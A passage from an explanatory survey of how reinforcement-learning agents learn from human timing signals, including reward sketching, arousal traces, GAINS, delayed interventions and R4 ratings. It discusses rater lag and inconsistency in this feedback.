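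Lag can also reverse the ranking of brief events. If the agent does one good thing and the rating rises a second later, the model learns to prefer what the agent was doing when the rating rose. This error occurs in every window that contains both moments.

These examples exaggerate the problem somewhat, since most raters probably move the mouse more than once every two minutes. A longer window would contain more pairs that a second's lag doesn't affect, but also more drift. Ji and Chen used the same window for everyone and suggest that a short warm-up could help find a better one for each rater. The warm-up could also use calibration events to measure each person's lag.

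In their tests, removing either the five-second window or the tie range made agents do worse. Both results support the method, although they don't show whether drift was the reason. Comparing ratings from the whole session also pairs behavior from early and late stages of the agent's learning, which may differ in many more ways.

### Curves drawn on recordings

Raters don't have to keep up with the agent if they are rating a recording. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, collected reward curves for recorded robot episodes, a method they call reward sketching. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, describe the rater as giving a continuous signal of the robot's progress toward a goal. Asking about progress is more specific than asking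 how well the robot is doing, so the rater's expectations affect the ratings less.

The curves train a reward model, which then assigns rewards for the new task to all the robot data the laboratory has stored, including attempts at other tasks. If a robot once pushed a block aside while reaching for something else, that episode can help teach the agent to push blocks. The agent learns entirely from these stored episodes and doesn't control a real robot until training is over.

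Cabi and colleagues report that the resulting agents handled both rigid and deformable objects on real robots and sometimes did better than people operating the robots by remote control. A rater working from a recording can go back and redraw a curve to correct any shift caused by reaction time, but can't see how the agent would have responded to the feedback.

A few researchers have used traces of people's feelings instead of judgments of the agent. *Go-Blend behavior and affect* (2021) treats the arousal traces of people who played a game as demonstrations for an agent. A program has no arousal to record, so the method assigns an arousal value to each game state. It rewards the agent for keeping these values close to the players' traces rather than for making them as high as possible, and it can combine this with a reward for scoring points.

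In *Play with Emotion* (2022), agents trained to follow the players' mean arousal trace produced traces that lay within or just outside its 95 percent confidence interval. So the agents found routes through the game with the right sequence of arousal values. This doesn't show whether people would find those routes equally exciting to play or watch, because the agents' arousal values come from the same kind of data as the target. A reward based on the order of arousal levels might suit the traces better than one based on their size, according to the 2021 paper.

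Neither method requires deciding what a rating of 0.7 is worth. In reward sketching, people rate progress, and the arousal agents only have to reproduce a curve. But if players report their excitement two seconds late, an agent rewarded for matching their trace moment by moment would learn to reach exciting places two seconds late as well.

### Late and inconsistent interventions

Some of the most detailed recent evidence on timing comes from systems without a dial, in which a person supervises a robot and takes over the controls when it is about to fail. The takeover serves as a signal to the robot that something went wrong.

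*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) measured how consistently people time such interventions. Two operators watched 100 videos of failing robots five times each and marked when they would have stepped in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. These differences arose when the same person watched the same video again, so even a separate lag correction for every rater and every event would not remove them. Some of the variation may be legitimate, since there is often no single right moment to step in.

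In the GAINS training method, the robot gets 10 points for success and loses 1 on the step just before an intervention. If the operator's timing varies, the robot sometimes loses a point for an action and sometimes doesn't, even in the same situation. An ordinary algorithm learns the average return, while GAINS learns the distribution of possible returns and chooses actions by the average of its lower part. For example, an action that returns 8 half the time and 0 otherwise averages 4, but the lowest 70 percent of its outcomes average only 2.3, so GAINS would prefer an action that always returns 3.

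On a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94 percent of the time, a 44 percent improvement over a method that treats every intervention as exact. Not all of the improvement came from handling inconsistent timing. Choosing actions by their poorer outcomes raised the success rate by 13.4 percent, while a separate adjustment for rare, large success rewards raised it by 30.7 percent. The researchers also didn't vary how inconsistent the operators were, so the size of the timing benefit remains uncertain.

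Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) varied the delay before an intervention in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. In one test, a program took over from a simulated walking figure when the figure's errors had built up to a chosen level, and the figure learned from the program's corrections. With equal amounts of data, the figure's average reward was 4,165 when the program took over early, 3,714 at an average delay and 3,343 when it took over late.

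This result isn't a direct estimate of how much harm lag would do with a dial. A late takeover changes what the agent learns, because it shows how to recover from a near-fall but not how to avoid one, whereas a late rating contains the same judgment as a prompt one and is only attached to the wrong moment.

Zhu and colleagues also worked with people, who supervised simulated cars and rated how late each takeover had been, from 1 (the car had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it had crashed or a crash was unavoidable). People are poor at estimating delays in numbers, but they usually know afterwards whether they were slow.

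The method uses these answers to decide which stretches of driving to compare. A stretch that led to a takeover counts as worse than one that didn't, provided the person was at least as tolerant of errors in the first case as in the second. From many such pairs, a model learns how bad each action is. On a simulated highway, 34 percent of the resulting agent's drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85 percent for an agent that only imitated the corrections. With much rougher labels for the delays, the first agent's figure rose to 58 percent. At a simulated intersection the gain was small, with 40 percent for the first agent and 45 percent for the imitator.

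Treating all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly because many of them were harmless. A similarly wide window worked for Deep TAMER in Bowling, where praise and criticism could cancel out over the irrelevant steps. A takeover is always criticism, so no praise offsets the blame assigned to the harmless steps before it.

Dial users could supply the same kind of label. After a session, a computer could replay the largest movements and ask them whether each was prompt, late or very late. Researchers could then use a longer time shift for the late movements, or give them less weight. This would take a few minutes and wouldn't distract users while they rate.

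Kharyal and colleagues avoid the timing problem by asking for a single rating of a whole stretch of behaviour, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Their method, R4, then has to infer which steps led to the rating. It takes one stretch from each category, adds up the rewards that the current model predicts for the steps in each stretch, and ranks the stretches by total. If a "neutral" stretch ranks below a "bad" one, training changes the predicted rewards until the order is right. Steps that are common in good stretches and rare in bad ones end up with high rewards.

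In a study with human raters on two robot tasks, R4 did better than an earlier method that also learns from such ratings, although results varied considerably between participants. Participants reported little mental effort. To allow for changing standards, R4 can start with several categories for poor behaviour and merge them as the agent improves.

However, these ratings are retrospective, and R4's theory assumes that a stretch with a higher rating also has a higher sum of momentary rewards. Most students' choices in the cold-water experiment violated this assumption. If people judge a robot's work in the same way, R4 could learn to give extra reward to whatever the robot does last.
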